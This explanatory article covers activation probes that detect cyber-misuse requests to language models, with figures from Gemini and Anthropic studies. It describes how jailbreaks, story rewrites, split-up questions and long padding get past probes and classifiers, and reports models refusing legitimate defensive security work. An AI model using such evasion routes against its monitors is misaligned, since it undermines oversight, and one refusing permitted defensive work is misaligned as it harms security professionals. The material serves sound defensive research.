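# Activation probes for detecting cyber misuse of language models, and whether they can tell attackers from defenders

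## Background: activations, misuse monitoring and security work

An activation probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, and turns them into a score for some property of that text. Developers have begun to train such probes to detect cyber misuse, meaning the use of a model to break into computer systems, damage them or steal from them. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, January 2026) described probes that Google DeepMind trained to spot attack requests in prompts to its Gemini models. In February 2026, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues announced cyber probes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Probes are appealing largely because they need little extra computation, since the model has already done nearly all of it. Cyber misuse is hard to detect because attackers and defenders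 do much of the same work with the same tools, and often ask a model for the same help.

### How a language model processes text

A tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model stores a vector (a list of numbers) for every token in its vocabulary, so a prompt of 1,000 tokens enters the model as 1,000 vectors, one for each position.

These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. As Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues explain in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), each layer works on the vector at each position in two steps. An attention step gathers information from that position and the ones before it, and a feed-forward step transforms the result. Both steps add their output to the vector and leave the earlier contents in the sum. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*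 (2026) puts this as an equation, which in simplified notation, with h for the vector at one position and ℓ for the layer, reads:

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + feed-forward(ℓ)

The word "shell" therefore starts as the same vector whether it follows a paragraph about web servers or one about a beach. Successive layers then add information from the preceding words, which makes the vectors in the two contexts increasingly different.

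An activation is the vector at one position after one layer. Some papers also use the word for the output of a single neuron inside the feed-forward step, but probes generally take the whole vector. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) describes a model, Gaperon, with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each vector, so a prompt of 1,000 tokens produces 32,000 activations, or about 131 million numbers. A probe usually takes a small fraction of these. Kramár and colleagues use one activation per token from a single layer near the middle of the model, which would be about four million numbers for the same prompt in a model of Gaperon's size.

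Each position in a prompt can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so its activation cannot reflect anything that comes later. Only the last position has access to the whole text. If a user pastes in a long, harmless file and puts the real request at the end, most of the activations come from positions before the request.

To produce output, the model converts the final layer's vector at the last position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. It picks one token, appends it to the text and runs again to get the next. Each new token produces new activations, so a probe can score an answer while the model is still writing it. The probes that Carlini and colleagues announced measure activations as the model responds, whereas Kramár and colleagues score only the user's input.

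Engineers don't assign meanings such as "attack" to individual activations, so researchers find out what information activations carry by collecting texts, marking each as harmful or harmless, and training a classifier to separate the two groups by their activations. A successful probe shows that activations on the texts marked harmful differ in some consistent way from activations on the others. The difference might be harmfulness, subject matter, vocabulary, or anything else that separates the two groups. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* therefore claims more than the method can show when it compares what its probes pick up to the model's "gut intuitions".

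### Refusals, text classifiers and probes

Developers have three main ways to stop a model from helping with an attack, and most use more than one.

The oldest safeguard is to train the model itself to refuse. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives credential theft as an example of a clearly malicious request that its models learn to refuse. Refusal training needs no separate system once the model is in use. But users find jailbreaks, inputs written to make a model or its safeguards fail, and Kramár and colleagues judge current training methods too weak to rely on alone.

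Refusal training also leads models to refuse legitimate defensive work. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 2,390 requests, all from defenders, collected at the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, an American contest in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the requests overall, 34.3% of those for malware analysis and 43.8% of those for system hardening (closing off weak points in a machine's configuration). These figures should be discounted somewhat because the models date from 2024 and the study detected refusals by matching phrases in the answers, counting vague and generic advice as refusal.

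A text classifier is a separate model that reads the prompt, the answer or both, and decides whether to let the exchange continue. The best-documented example is Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), trained on synthetic examples generated from written rules about what to allow. Anthropic reports that the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and 0.38 percentage points to its refusal rate on a sample of real conversations. The rules concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so the success rate does not carry over to cyber requests. The usual objection to text classifiers is their cost. Kramár and colleagues point out that checking every exchange with a monitor as capable as the model itself could double the cost.

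Users can also get past text classifiers by disguising text. Attackers who tested Anthropic's first system got the model to call dangerous reagents "food flavorings", so a classifier that saw only the answer had little to flag. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a classifier that evaluates the answer alongside the prompt as the model generates it.

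A probe takes a model's activations as its input and is far smaller than a text classifier. The simplest kind multiplies each number in the activation vector by a learned weight and adds up the results. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that simple probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the model they guarded, with virtually no extra computation. However, a classifier that small is not a demanding baseline. Because a probe learns from the activations of a particular model, a new model generally needs a new probe, and only someone with access to the model's internals can train or run one.

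Unlike refusal training, which changes how the model behaves, a probe leaves the model unchanged and returns a score. The developer still has to decide how to respond to that score.

### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

The system flags a text when its score is above a chosen threshold. Suppose a probe scores 1,000 benign requests and 100 malicious ones on a scale from 0 to 1. With the threshold at 0.5, it flags 50 of the benign requests and 90 of the malicious ones. The false positive rate is the share of benign texts that the probe flags, here 50 out of 1,000, or 5%. The false negative rate is the share of malicious texts that it misses, here 10 out of 100, or 10%.

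With the threshold raised to 0.8, the same probe flags only 10 benign requests, for a false positive rate of 1%, but it catches only 70 of the malicious ones, so the false negative rate rises to 30%. Either rate alone is an incomplete result, because a developer can get zero false negatives by flagging everything or zero false positives by flagging nothing.

Developers set the threshold according to which mistakes they will tolerate, and they choose differently. Kramár and colleagues minimise a weighted combination of the two error rates, giving the most weight to false alarms on ordinary, non-cyber traffic. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues calibrated some of their text classifiers to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot exchanges, and then measured how many attacks got through. For Claude Fable 5, a model with strong cyber capabilities, Anthropic describes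 a "safety margin" within which it deliberately blocks many harmless requests that are close to dangerous ones. The company made this margin wider than for its earlier models. Because this blocking is a policy choice, a more accurate classifier would help security professionals whose requests fall within the margin only if Anthropic then chose to narrow it.

### The vocabulary of security work

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone make a system do something its owner did not intend. A patch is a software change that removes the flaw. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's newest model excels at finding security vulnerabilities*, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found over 500 zero-days during Anthropic's testing.

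In one of those finds, Carlini and colleagues had the model look for bugs in GhostScript, a program that processes PDF and PostScript files. The model first tried fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of random inputs to see what breaks it, and then tried reading the code. Neither method found much. It then went through the project's record of past changes, found an earlier security fix, and searched for other places where the code called the same function without the protection that the fix had added. It found one and built a file that makes GhostScript crash.

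That file is a proof of concept, which demonstrates that the flaw is real. An exploit is an input or program that uses a flaw to get something, such as the ability to run commands on another person's machine. People in the field use the terms loosely, and a crash file can be an early version of an exploit. Maintainers want the crash file because a bug report with one is much harder to dismiss. Carlini and colleagues mention that invented bug reports are a growing burden on volunteer projects.

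In a penetration test, the owner of a system has someone try to break into it. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is blunt about the methods: under one definition in NIST's *penetration testing* entry, testers often launch real attacks on real systems, "using the same tools and techniques used by actual attackers". A red team goes after a broader target. NIST's *red team exercise* entry describes a simulated attempt by an adversary to compromise an organisation's missions or business processes, which tests the people and procedures along with the software. (AI developers have borrowed the term, and in papers about probes "red-teaming" usually means trying to get past the safeguards on a model.)

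Malware analysis means taking malicious software apart to learn what it does and how to detect it. Anthropic's list for Fable 5 classifies reverse engineering malware as benign but prohibits developing, modifying or debugging it. An analyst who has to repair a broken sample before it will run in a test environment is doing something very close to what the list prohibits.

Defenders in all of these jobs have to handle attackers' materials. The work is legitimate if they have authorisation, meaning permission from the system's owner to test or attack it.

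### The same request from a defender and an intruder

After a company publishes a patch for a flaw in its file server, an administrator might install the patch and ask a language model for a working exploit of the flaw. She plans to run the exploit against an unpatched test copy of the server and then a patched one. If it succeeds on the first and fails on the second, the patch works.

An intruder reads the same announcement and also asks for a working exploit, knowing that many organisations take weeks to install patches. Anthropic says it blocks automatic exploit generation because attackers can sometimes build exploits from public vulnerability reports or from the patches themselves.

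The two requests may match word for word, and the same code would satisfy both. They differ in who owns the server the code will run on and whether the owner agreed to it. OpenAI makes the same point about an even milder request, "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come before either a repair or a break-in.

The administrator could explain why she is asking, but the intruder could easily lie and give the same explanation. The models that Campbell and colleagues tested refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation, for instance by saying that the user was on the defending team, and 11.6% of those that did not. When the researchers reworded those requests to remove the mention, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. One reason they suggest is that models have come to treat such claims as a warning sign because jailbreaks often contain false ones.

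Whether a probe can recognise offensive technique is a separate question from whether it can recognise malicious use. Offensive technique includes writing an exploit, spreading malware and stealing passwords. Use is malicious when the person asking has no authorisation and means harm. The evidence of technique is in the conversation, because an exploit is recognisable whoever asks for it. The conversation may also contain evidence of malicious use, as when a user asks for a ransom note to go with the code, but it may contain none.

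A probe's error rates may not show whether it detects malicious intent or only attack techniques. If a test set contains exploit requests marked malicious and cookery questions marked benign, a probe can score almost perfectly by recognising technique alone. If the benign group also includes the administrator's request, the same probe will wrongly flag it. Kramár and colleagues stress how closely harmful prompts resemble valuable defensive ones, so they include hard negatives, benign requests that look much like attacks, in both training and testing.

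A developer might also decide to judge requests by technique alone. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that existing policies block benign defensive work and let malicious requests through when the user hides the intent. It proposes rating each request on five properties: how much it contributes to an attack, how risky that attack is, how much it helps defence, how often legitimate users are likely to ask for it, and how technically complex it is. A rule that considers only the request is designed to give the administrator and the intruder the same answer. Anthropic's treatment of exploit development on Fable 5 has much the same effect. The company accepts that this is part of security professionals' daily work, but expects to block it until it has better ways to limit access to people it knows to be legitimate. On some of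 its other models, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* opens exploit development to vetted organisations.

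## How a probe turns activations into a misuse score

A probe learns a developer's policy on exploit requests only from labelled examples. If the labellers mark the administrator's request for an exploit as harmful, the probe will learn to give requests like hers a high score. To train the probe, the developer runs the labelled texts through the language model, records the activations at a chosen layer, and fits weights that separate the harmful texts from the benign ones. The trained probe then uses those weights to score every token of a new text. An aggregation rule combines the token scores into one score for the text, which the system compares with the threshold.

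### Probes as a diagnostic tool

Probes began as a way to study neural networks. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) measured how useful the activations in each layer of an image classifier were for telling images apart. They trained a separate linear classifier, called a probe, on each layer's activations to predict what the image showed, without altering the network itself.

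In ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, a probe on the raw pixels misclassified 99% of images, while a probe after the last block of layers misclassified 31%. The error fell at almost every step in between. The deeper layers hold information about the picture in a form that a weighted sum can use, though they cannot contain more of it than the pixels do. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with a page of computer code that encodes the same lion. The code contains more information, but a person could recognize the lion in time to react only from the photograph.

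In their experiment on a small network for recognising handwritten digits, the probes' error fell from 8% on the pixels to 2% in the layers, even though the network was untrained and its weights were random. An accurate probe therefore does not prove that the network has learned the concept in question.

### Labelled texts and the choice of layer

Kramár and colleagues had cybersecurity experts collect and label short attack prompts, and combined these with ordinary user traffic and a few longer conversations. The training set contained only 3,175 texts. Of these, 41 were multi-turn attacks, in which a conversation starts innocently and becomes malicious over several turns.

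Other teams have used language models for most of this work. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations that might lead to serious harm, a category that covers medical emergencies as well as misuse. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write about 8,000 training texts. The first attempts relied too much on telltale words, so the researchers filtered out texts in which such words dominated and any that GPT-4o rated as ambiguous. This only partly solved the problem. The finished probe gave a high-stakes score to a question about collecting a food delivery through the emergency exit, but a low score to the same question with the word "emergency" deleted.

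In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on labels from a text classifier, which gave each exchange a probability of being harmful. Labels from their usual synthetic-data pipeline worked about as well. A probe trained on another classifier's output tends to reproduce that classifier's mistakes, so agreement between the two is weak evidence that either is right.

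The developer also has to choose which layers' activations to use. Kramár and colleagues used the middle layer. McKenzie and colleagues tested different layers of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model with 80 layers, by repeatedly training on part of the data and checking accuracy on the rest. Accuracy rose until layer 30 and then slowly declined, and they used layer 31, which had done best in an earlier round of the same test. Cunningham and colleagues joined the activations from all layers into one long vector for each token, and found that using fewer layers consistently let more attacks through.

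A probe that reads every layer is less convenient to train. Kramár and colleagues used a single layer, so they could save all the activations to disk once and try many probe designs on them. They note that storage grows with the number of layers, which is probably why Cunningham and colleagues recommend regenerating the activations during training by rerunning the model.

### Fitting the weights

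A linear probe has one weight for each number in the activation vector, plus a constant. Write x(j) for the activation at token j, w for the weights and b for the constant. The token's score is:

z(j) = w · x(j) + b

The dot stands for the weighted sum of the activation's numbers. The score can be any positive or negative number. A function called the sigmoid, written σ, converts a score into a probability between 0 and 1:

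σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A score of 0 becomes a probability of 0.5, a score of +5 becomes 0.993 and a score of −2 becomes 0.12. A higher score always gives a higher probability, so the developer can set the threshold on either scale with the same result.

Training looks for the weights that make these probabilities match the labels. The usual measure of mismatch is the cross-entropy loss. For a text with label y (1 if harmful, 0 if benign) and predicted probability p, it is:

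loss = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

If the text is harmful, only the first term counts. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, 0.1 gives 2.3, and 0.01 gives 4.6, so confident mistakes increase the loss most. The training program adds up the loss over all the texts, calculates which small change to each weight would reduce it, makes the change and repeats. Kramár and colleagues did this for 1,000 steps, using the entire training set at each step.

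Training a linear probe is a convex problem, as Alain and Bengio point out, so it cannot get stuck at a solution that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall. Probes that contain a small neural network, as most of Kramár and colleagues' designs do, lack this guarantee, and their results depend on the random values from which training starts. Kramár and colleagues trained each design from 100 different starting points and kept the version with the lowest error on a separate validation set.

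A low loss on the training texts is weak evidence that a probe works. Each activation in Llama-3.3-70B has 8,192 numbers, so a linear probe has about as many weights as McKenzie and colleagues had training texts. With that many weights, it could fit almost any labelling of those texts, including a random one. Researchers therefore judge probes on texts they kept out of training.

Each label applies to a whole text and doesn't mark which tokens make a prompt an attack. The loss depends only on the combined score, so training doesn't supervise the token scores directly. How meaningful they are depends partly on the rule used to combine them during training.

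### From token scores to a text score

The simplest rule takes the mean. For a text of n tokens, the mean-pooled linear probe computes:

score = [z(1) + z(2) + … + z(n)] / n

Averaging the token scores works well when the whole text is about the same thing, but a short harmful passage in a long text has little effect on the mean. Suppose 10,000 tokens of harmless code score −2 each and a harmful 20-token request scores +5 per token. The mean is (−20,000 + 100) / 10,020 ≈ −1.99, compared with −2 without the request. Only 50 harmless tokens at −2 are needed to cancel the scores of the 20 harmful ones.

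Researchers call this dilution. It was severe in Kramár and colleagues' tests, where the mean-pooled probe missed 99% of the attacks placed in long prompts.

A probe could avoid this problem by scoring only the last token, whose activation can draw on the entire text. McKenzie and colleagues tried this and found that it consistently performed poorly. The model computes that activation to predict the next word, and the activation may not retain everything relevant about a request many thousands of tokens earlier in a form a linear probe can use.

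Another option is a running average that favours recent tokens. An exponential moving average (EMA) starts at E(0) = 0 and updates at each token:

E(j) = α × z(j) + (1 − α) × E(j−1)

The score for the text is the highest value E reaches. Kramár and colleagues set α to 0.5, following earlier work by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, so each new token counts for half of E and everything before it for the other half. In the example, E settles at −2 during the harmless code. The first token of the request raises it to 1.5, the second to 3.25 and the third to 4.13, and by the end of the request it is almost exactly 5. The latest four tokens carry 94% of the weight in the average, so the influence of earlier tokens fades quickly.

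The maximum of rolling means gives equal weight to every token in a short window instead. For a window of T tokens, the probe computes:

score = the largest value of [z(i) + z(i+1) + … + z(i+T−1)] / T over all starting positions i

In the example, the best ten-token window lies entirely inside the request and scores +5. The score depends on the window's length. McKenzie and colleagues used 40 tokens, and the best window of that length would score +1.5 because it would contain the 20 harmful tokens and 20 harmless ones.

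All of these rules fix the weight of each token in advance. An attention probe learns which tokens should count. In Kramár and colleagues' version, a small neural network with two layers of 100 units first transforms each activation into a shorter vector, y(j). The probe then computes two numbers for the token: a relevance s(j) = q · y(j) and a value r(j) = v · y(j), where training sets both q and v. The score is the average of the values, weighted by relevance:

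score = [e^s(1) × r(1) + … + e^s(n) × r(n)] / [e^s(1) + … + e^s(n)]

A probe can have several pairs of q and v, known as heads, and add up their results. McKenzie and colleagues examined how relevance and value interact in a simpler probe, with one head and no extra network. In a text about laundering money, the words "money" and "launder" had high relevance and high value, so the text got a high score. In another text, "jammer" had a high value, but the probe gave most relevance to "research" and "purposes", and the overall score was low.

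Attention probes reduce dilution but do not remove it, because every token still gets some weight. Suppose each token of the 20-token request has a relevance 6 higher than that of each harmless token, which gives it about 400 times as much weight. Using the same values of +5 and −2, the request then has 45% of the total weight in the 10,020-token text, and the score is +1.1. With a million harmless tokens instead of 10,000, the request's share falls below 1% and the score falls to −1.9. Inputs of about this length appear in Kramár and colleagues' data, where the long benign prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, mostly copied from code repositories.

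When Kramár and colleagues tested the standard attention probe on long prompts, it missed 88% of the attacks and flagged none of the benign prompts. These results contradict their claim that attention probes flag long prompts too often.

Their alternative, MultiMax, drops the relevance weights and takes the highest value that any token reaches. With several heads, each with its own v, the score is:

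score = [largest r(j) for head 1] + [largest r(j) for head 2] + … + [largest r(j) for head H]

Different heads can take their maximum from different tokens. Padding a prompt with harmless text cannot lower this score provided the request's own activations stay the same. (An attacker who puts the padding in front of the request may change them, because later positions attend to earlier ones.)

The team also combined the two ideas by calculating the attention-weighted average inside a sliding window of ten tokens and taking the highest result. With a window covering positions t−9 to t, the formula is:

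score = the largest value, over all t, of [e^s(t−9) × r(t−9) + … + e^s(t) × r(t)] / [e^s(t−9) + … + e^s(t)]

They call this the max of rolling means attention probe and chose it for most of their further experiments. The probe still weights tokens by relevance within each window, but it weights each token against only nine others, however long the prompt is.

An automated search produced similar designs. Kramár and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program, building on the versions that score best. They started it from an attention probe, and it generated about 2,500 designs. An early one was MultiMax with learned weights for the heads. The best design from the end of the run used both the highest and the lowest value of each feature across the text. The search scored designs partly on long prompts, so rules that resist dilution would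 tend to score better.

The rules differ just as much when only one token scores high by accident. The table shows their results for two invented texts, each with 10,000 tokens that score −2.

| Aggregation rule | With 20 consecutive tokens at +5 | With a single token at +5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mean of all tokens | −1.99 | −2.00 |
| Highest EMA, α = 0.5 | 5.00 | 1.50 |
| Highest ten-token mean | 5.00 | −1.30 |
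| Highest 40-token mean | 1.50 | −1.83 |
| Highest single token | 5.00 | 5.00 |

With a threshold of 0, the mean misses the request, while the EMA and the single-token maximum flag a text because of one stray token. Both rolling means give the right result here, but the 40-token window would miss a request of fewer than 12 tokens.

### The price of taking a maximum

Taking a maximum gives a benign text many chances to set off a false alarm. If each token has an independent chance p of scoring above the threshold by accident, the chance that at least one of n tokens does so is:

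1 − (1 − p)^n

If p, the chance of a false positive per token, is one in a million, a benign text of 1,000 tokens is flagged 0.1% of the time, which a developer might well accept. The rate rises to 9.5% at 100,000 tokens and 63% at a million. To keep it at 0.1% for million-token texts, p would have to be about one in a billion.

Real token scores are correlated because neighbouring tokens share most of their context. Accidental high scores therefore tend to cluster, and a million tokens offer fewer separate chances of a false alarm than the formula assumes. The chance of a false alarm still rises with prompt length, though. In Kramár and colleagues' tests, the probes that used single-token maxima wrongly flagged between 2% and 82% of long benign prompts, depending on their design and training.

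Training explains part of that range. A probe trained with the mean can give a few tokens in a benign text very high scores with almost no penalty, as long as the other tokens cancel them out. If the developer then switches to a maximum, those tokens determine the result. This applies to the EMA probe, which Kramár and colleagues trained as a mean probe, applying the moving average only afterwards. It wrongly flagged 75% of their benign multi-turn security conversations, compared with 8% for the mean.

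The threshold also has to suit the aggregation rule. Kramár and colleagues count a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. They chose each probe's threshold on short validation texts, but a threshold high enough for a few hundred tokens can be much too low for a million. This probably contributed to the false alarms on long prompts.

A developer could instead train on long texts from the start. When Kramár and colleagues trained an attention probe this way, it missed very few long attacks, but training took 22 times as much compute. The activations for the full set of long prompts did not fit in the memory of the training chips. Their rolling and AlphaEvolve probes had nearly the same overall error after training only on short texts.

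### Scoring a response as the model writes it

Prompts are easier to score than responses because the model processes the whole prompt before writing anything. The probe therefore has every activation it needs, and the system can block the request before the user receives any text. Kramár and colleagues scored only prompts and did not study whether a probe could flag a response partway through.

A probe has to score a response before it is finished, but each new activation can draw on the whole prompt and everything the model has written so far. This helps with requests that look harmless until the model puts the pieces together. Cunningham and colleagues describe attackers who split a harmful question across several functions in a block of code and told the model to assemble and answer it. The researchers found that such attacks often became detectable after the model began to respond, because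 it reassembled the pieces in ways that resembled the ciphers their classifiers had learned to block.

Updating a score takes little memory. For an EMA, the system stores one number and applies the update formula to each new token's score. A maximum also needs one stored number, which changes only when a token's score exceeds it. A ten-token rolling mean needs the last ten scores and the highest mean so far.

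The attention probe looks harder, because a new token changes the weight of every earlier one. Kramár and colleagues show that there is no need to go back over them. For each head, the system stores the current weighted average A and the total weight so far, Z. When a new token arrives with relevance s and value r, the update is:

new Z = Z + e^s

β = e^s / new Z

new A = A + β × (r − A)

For instance, if the average is −2, the total weight is 3, and the new token has a weight of 1 and a value of +5, then β is 1/4 and the new average is −2 + 7/4 = −0.25. The system can then discard the token's activation. In practice, it stores the logarithm of Z because Z can grow too large for the computer's number format. Computation grows in proportion to the length of the text, while memory use stays constant.

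To stop a response midway, the system must compare the running score with the threshold after every token or small batch of tokens, and hold back the new text until the check is done, since it cannot take back what the user has already read. It blocks the rest of the response as soon as the running score crosses the threshold, even if later tokens would have brought the score back down. This amounts to judging the response by its highest running score, so longer responses are more likely to trigger a false alarm, whichever average the probe uses.

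During training, Cunningham and colleagues smooth the probe's scores by averaging them over the latest 16 tokens, so that one stray token cannot make a response look harmful. In use, they replace this average with an exponential moving average (EMA), because it requires storing one number instead of the last 16 scores. They did not try training with the EMA, so it is unclear how much the switch reduces accuracy.

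Training is also harder for responses than for prompts, because the label describes the whole exchange while the probe has to be right at every step. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph, then one gives harmful instructions (label 1) and the other stays harmless (label 0). The activations during the shared paragraph are identical, so ordinary cross-entropy training would push the probe's probability of harm there towards 0.5, although nothing harmful has happened yet.

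To avoid this, Cunningham and colleagues give each position its own loss and weight the losses by how harmful the probe currently rates that position. With m(t) for the smoothed score at position t, the weight is:

weight(t) = e^m(t) / [sum of e^m over all scored positions]

The formula can also include a setting that makes the weighting sharper or flatter, which they left at its neutral value of 1.

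Suppose a harmful exchange has 100 positions that score −3, before the harm begins, and 20 that score +3 afterwards. The plain average of the losses would be 2.5, nearly all of it from the opening, which the probe correctly scored as harmless. With the weights, the opening counts for about 1% of the total and the loss drops to 0.09. In a harmless exchange where 119 positions score −3 and one wrongly scores +3, that one position gets 77% of the weight. Training therefore penalizes the probe only slightly for low scores before the harm begins, but heavily for a confident false alarm.

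Combining the weighted loss with smoothing let fewer attacks through than either did alone. These tests, like those of Anthropic's earlier text classifiers, did not cover cyber requests. An attack counted as stopped if the classifier flagged it at any point in the response. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this may understate the attackers' success, since a response can include usable instructions before the classifier flags it.

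### Computing cost per token

Counting arithmetic operations gives an estimate of how little computation a probe adds. The following figures are illustrative and cover only that added computation.

A linear probe on one layer of Llama-3.3-70B performs 8,192 multiplications and about as many additions per token, or roughly 16,000 operations. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that the model itself needs 140 billion operations per token, about two for each of its 70 billion parameters. That is about 8.5 million times as many as the probe needs.

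More elaborate probes need more computation. Putting a two-layer network of the size that Kramár and colleagues use in front of an attention probe would take about 1.7 million operations per token in the same model. This is some 100 times as many as the linear probe needs, but still only about 1/80,000 of the model's own computation. Google has not published the size of Gemini's activations, so the figures for Google's probes may differ.

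Cunningham and colleagues similarly estimate that a linear probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, takes 377,000 operations per token. A separate text classifier with 4 billion parameters takes 8 billion, about 21,000 times as many. They assume that Gemma has 46 layers with 4,096 numbers per activation, but McKenzie and colleagues list 62 layers and 5,376 numbers. With the larger figures, the probe would take about 670,000 operations, and the classifier would still take about 12,000 times as many.

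These counts exclude training the probe, moving activations to wherever it runs, and running any second classifier that checks what the probe flags. When Cunningham and colleagues paired a probe with a text classifier in this way, the text classifier used nearly all of the combined compute, even though it read only a fraction of the exchanges.

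## How well probes recognise cyber-attack requests

Probes need little compute, but they are useful only if they catch attacks without flagging too many harmless requests. The most detailed public evidence on cyber requests comes from Kramár and colleagues, who tested 13 probe variants on activations from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model. They compared the probes with three Gemini models that read the same prompts as text. They tested only inputs, so the results don't cover attacks that become recognisable only once the model answers.

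Most of the results below are for the max of rolling means attention probe, which the researchers call the selected probe. It scores a prompt by its highest-scoring ten-token window.

### The test data

The study measures errors on nine sets of prompts. Four are benign, so any flag on them is a false alarm:

- Ordinary short requests. In the test set these are all coding prompts.
- Short hard negatives, which cybersecurity experts collected and labelled. They include questions about how the 2017 Equifax breach worked, requests to review code for vulnerabilities, and queries from people using training platforms.
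- Multi-turn hard negatives, which are synthetic conversations about security that seem to be building up to an attack but never get there.
- Long benign prompts. The researchers took ordinary coding requests, had Gemini recall several related GitHub repositories, and pasted that code before or after the request until the prompt was close to Gemini's limit of about a million tokens.

The other five sets contain attacks. The short attacks are under 10,000 tokens, and the study's example is "How do I execute a SQL injection attack". SQL injection means sending database commands through a website's input fields so that the database runs them. The multi-turn attacks are synthetic conversations. For the long attacks, the researchers placed a harmful request at the start of a large amount of code, at the end, or just before the last repository.

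The two remaining sets disguise the short attacks. In one, the researchers applied publicly known jailbreaks, such as adding a string of characters that an automated search had found to weaken refusals. In the other, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each attack as a story where the request fit naturally. Rewriting can accidentally make a request harmless, so the researchers used a language model to check that the answer to the rewritten prompt was at least as harmful as the answer a Gemini model without safety training gave to the original.

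The training, validation and test splits share no prompts. Training left out long prompts, jailbreaks and rewritten attacks, so the results on those sets show how a probe performs under distribution shift. The ordinary traffic also shifts, because the training prompts came from one Google product and the test prompts from another. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026), a study of malicious-input probes on three open models, goes further by holding out each of 13 public benchmarks in turn.

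It is unclear how many hard negatives the probes were trained on. The study's overview marks both kinds of hard negative as training data, but its breakdown of the 3,175 training texts lists only 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 ordinary requests and 41 multi-turn attacks.

### A threshold set for ordinary users

Each probe's threshold is the one that gives the lowest weighted average of its error rates on the validation texts:

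weighted error = [sum of (weight × error rate)] / [sum of weights]

False alarms on ordinary traffic have a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on hard negatives 2. One extra percentage point of false alarms on ordinary traffic therefore counts as much as 25 extra points on one set of hard negatives.

At a threshold of 0.5, the imaginary probe from the background section flagged 5% of benign requests and missed 10% of attacks. At 0.8, it flagged 1% and missed 30%. If the benign requests are ordinary traffic, the weighted error is (50 × 5 + 5 × 10) / 55 = 5.5% at the lower threshold and (50 × 1 + 5 × 30) / 55 = 3.6% at the higher one, so the rule gives a threshold of 0.8. If they are hard negatives, their weight is 2 instead of 50, the errors are 8.6% and 21.7%, and the rule gives a threshold of 0.5.

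Kramár and colleagues chose these weights because attacks are rare and because they want almost no false alarms on non-cyber prompts but accept an occasional one on security questions. Someone who asks security questions all day can therefore get several false alarms a week. Anthropic makes a similar trade-off when it blocks harmless requests inside Fable 5's safety margin.

Requests from security professionals may have influenced the threshold even less than a weight of 2 suggests. According to the study's overview of its data, the validation split contained only ordinary short requests and short attacks, with no hard negatives. The overview may be incomplete, since an appendix gives validation counts for several other sets, but hard negatives are not among them. If the split did lack hard negatives, the threshold balanced false alarms on ordinary requests against missed attacks, and false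 alarms on security work played no part in setting it.

### Error rates on short prompts and conversations

The table shows the selected probe's results beside those of two Gemini models used as classifiers. The second column applies only to the probe.

| Test set | Such texts in training? | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Benign prompts wrongly flagged** | | | | |
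| Ordinary short requests | Yes | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Short hard negatives | Yes | 6.71% | 14.09% | 6.71% |
| Multi-turn hard negatives | Yes | 11.48% | 19.67% | 13.11% |
| Long benign prompts | No | 1.23% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| **Attacks missed** | | | | |
| Short attacks | Yes | 8.58% | 8.58% | 16.01% |
| Multi-turn attacks | Yes | 26.25% | 13.51% | 20.85% |
| Long attacks | No | 3.03% | 6.06% | 13.42% |
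| Known jailbreaks | No | 2.41% | 8.74% | 10.64% |
| Rewritten attacks | No | 42.46% | 20.65% | 33.87% |

The selected probe's false positive rate on ordinary requests is low but still matters at Google's scale. It would flag 7,000 out of a million benign coding prompts. The rate is almost ten times as high on short security questions, and higher still on security conversations.

These rates may make the probe look more accurate on professionals' requests than it is. The study's examples of hard negatives are fairly mild: a piece of history, a code review and a student's exercise. None resembles a request from an administrator who wants a working exploit to check her patch. The experts would probably have labelled that request as an attack, since even a bare question about how to carry out SQL injection counts as one. The 6.71% therefore measures false alarms on security questions that look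 harmless to an expert, and penetration testers will probably set off the probe more often.

With higher thresholds, the same probe design can wrongly flag far fewer requests from security users. An earlier version of the rule led to such thresholds because it gave missed attacks a weight of 1. The selected design then wrongly flagged 2.01% of the short hard negatives and 1.64% of the multi-turn ones, but it missed 16.71% of short attacks, 39.38% of multi-turn attacks and 69.61% of rewritten ones. The researchers judged those miss rates too high and raised the weight to 5.

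Nearly every probe in the study struggles to detect multi-turn attacks. The training data included very few of them, and their harmful purpose emerges gradually, so there may be no short passage that looks clearly malicious. The linear probe with a moving average missed only 5.41% of these attacks, but it did so by flagging most of the harmless security conversations too.

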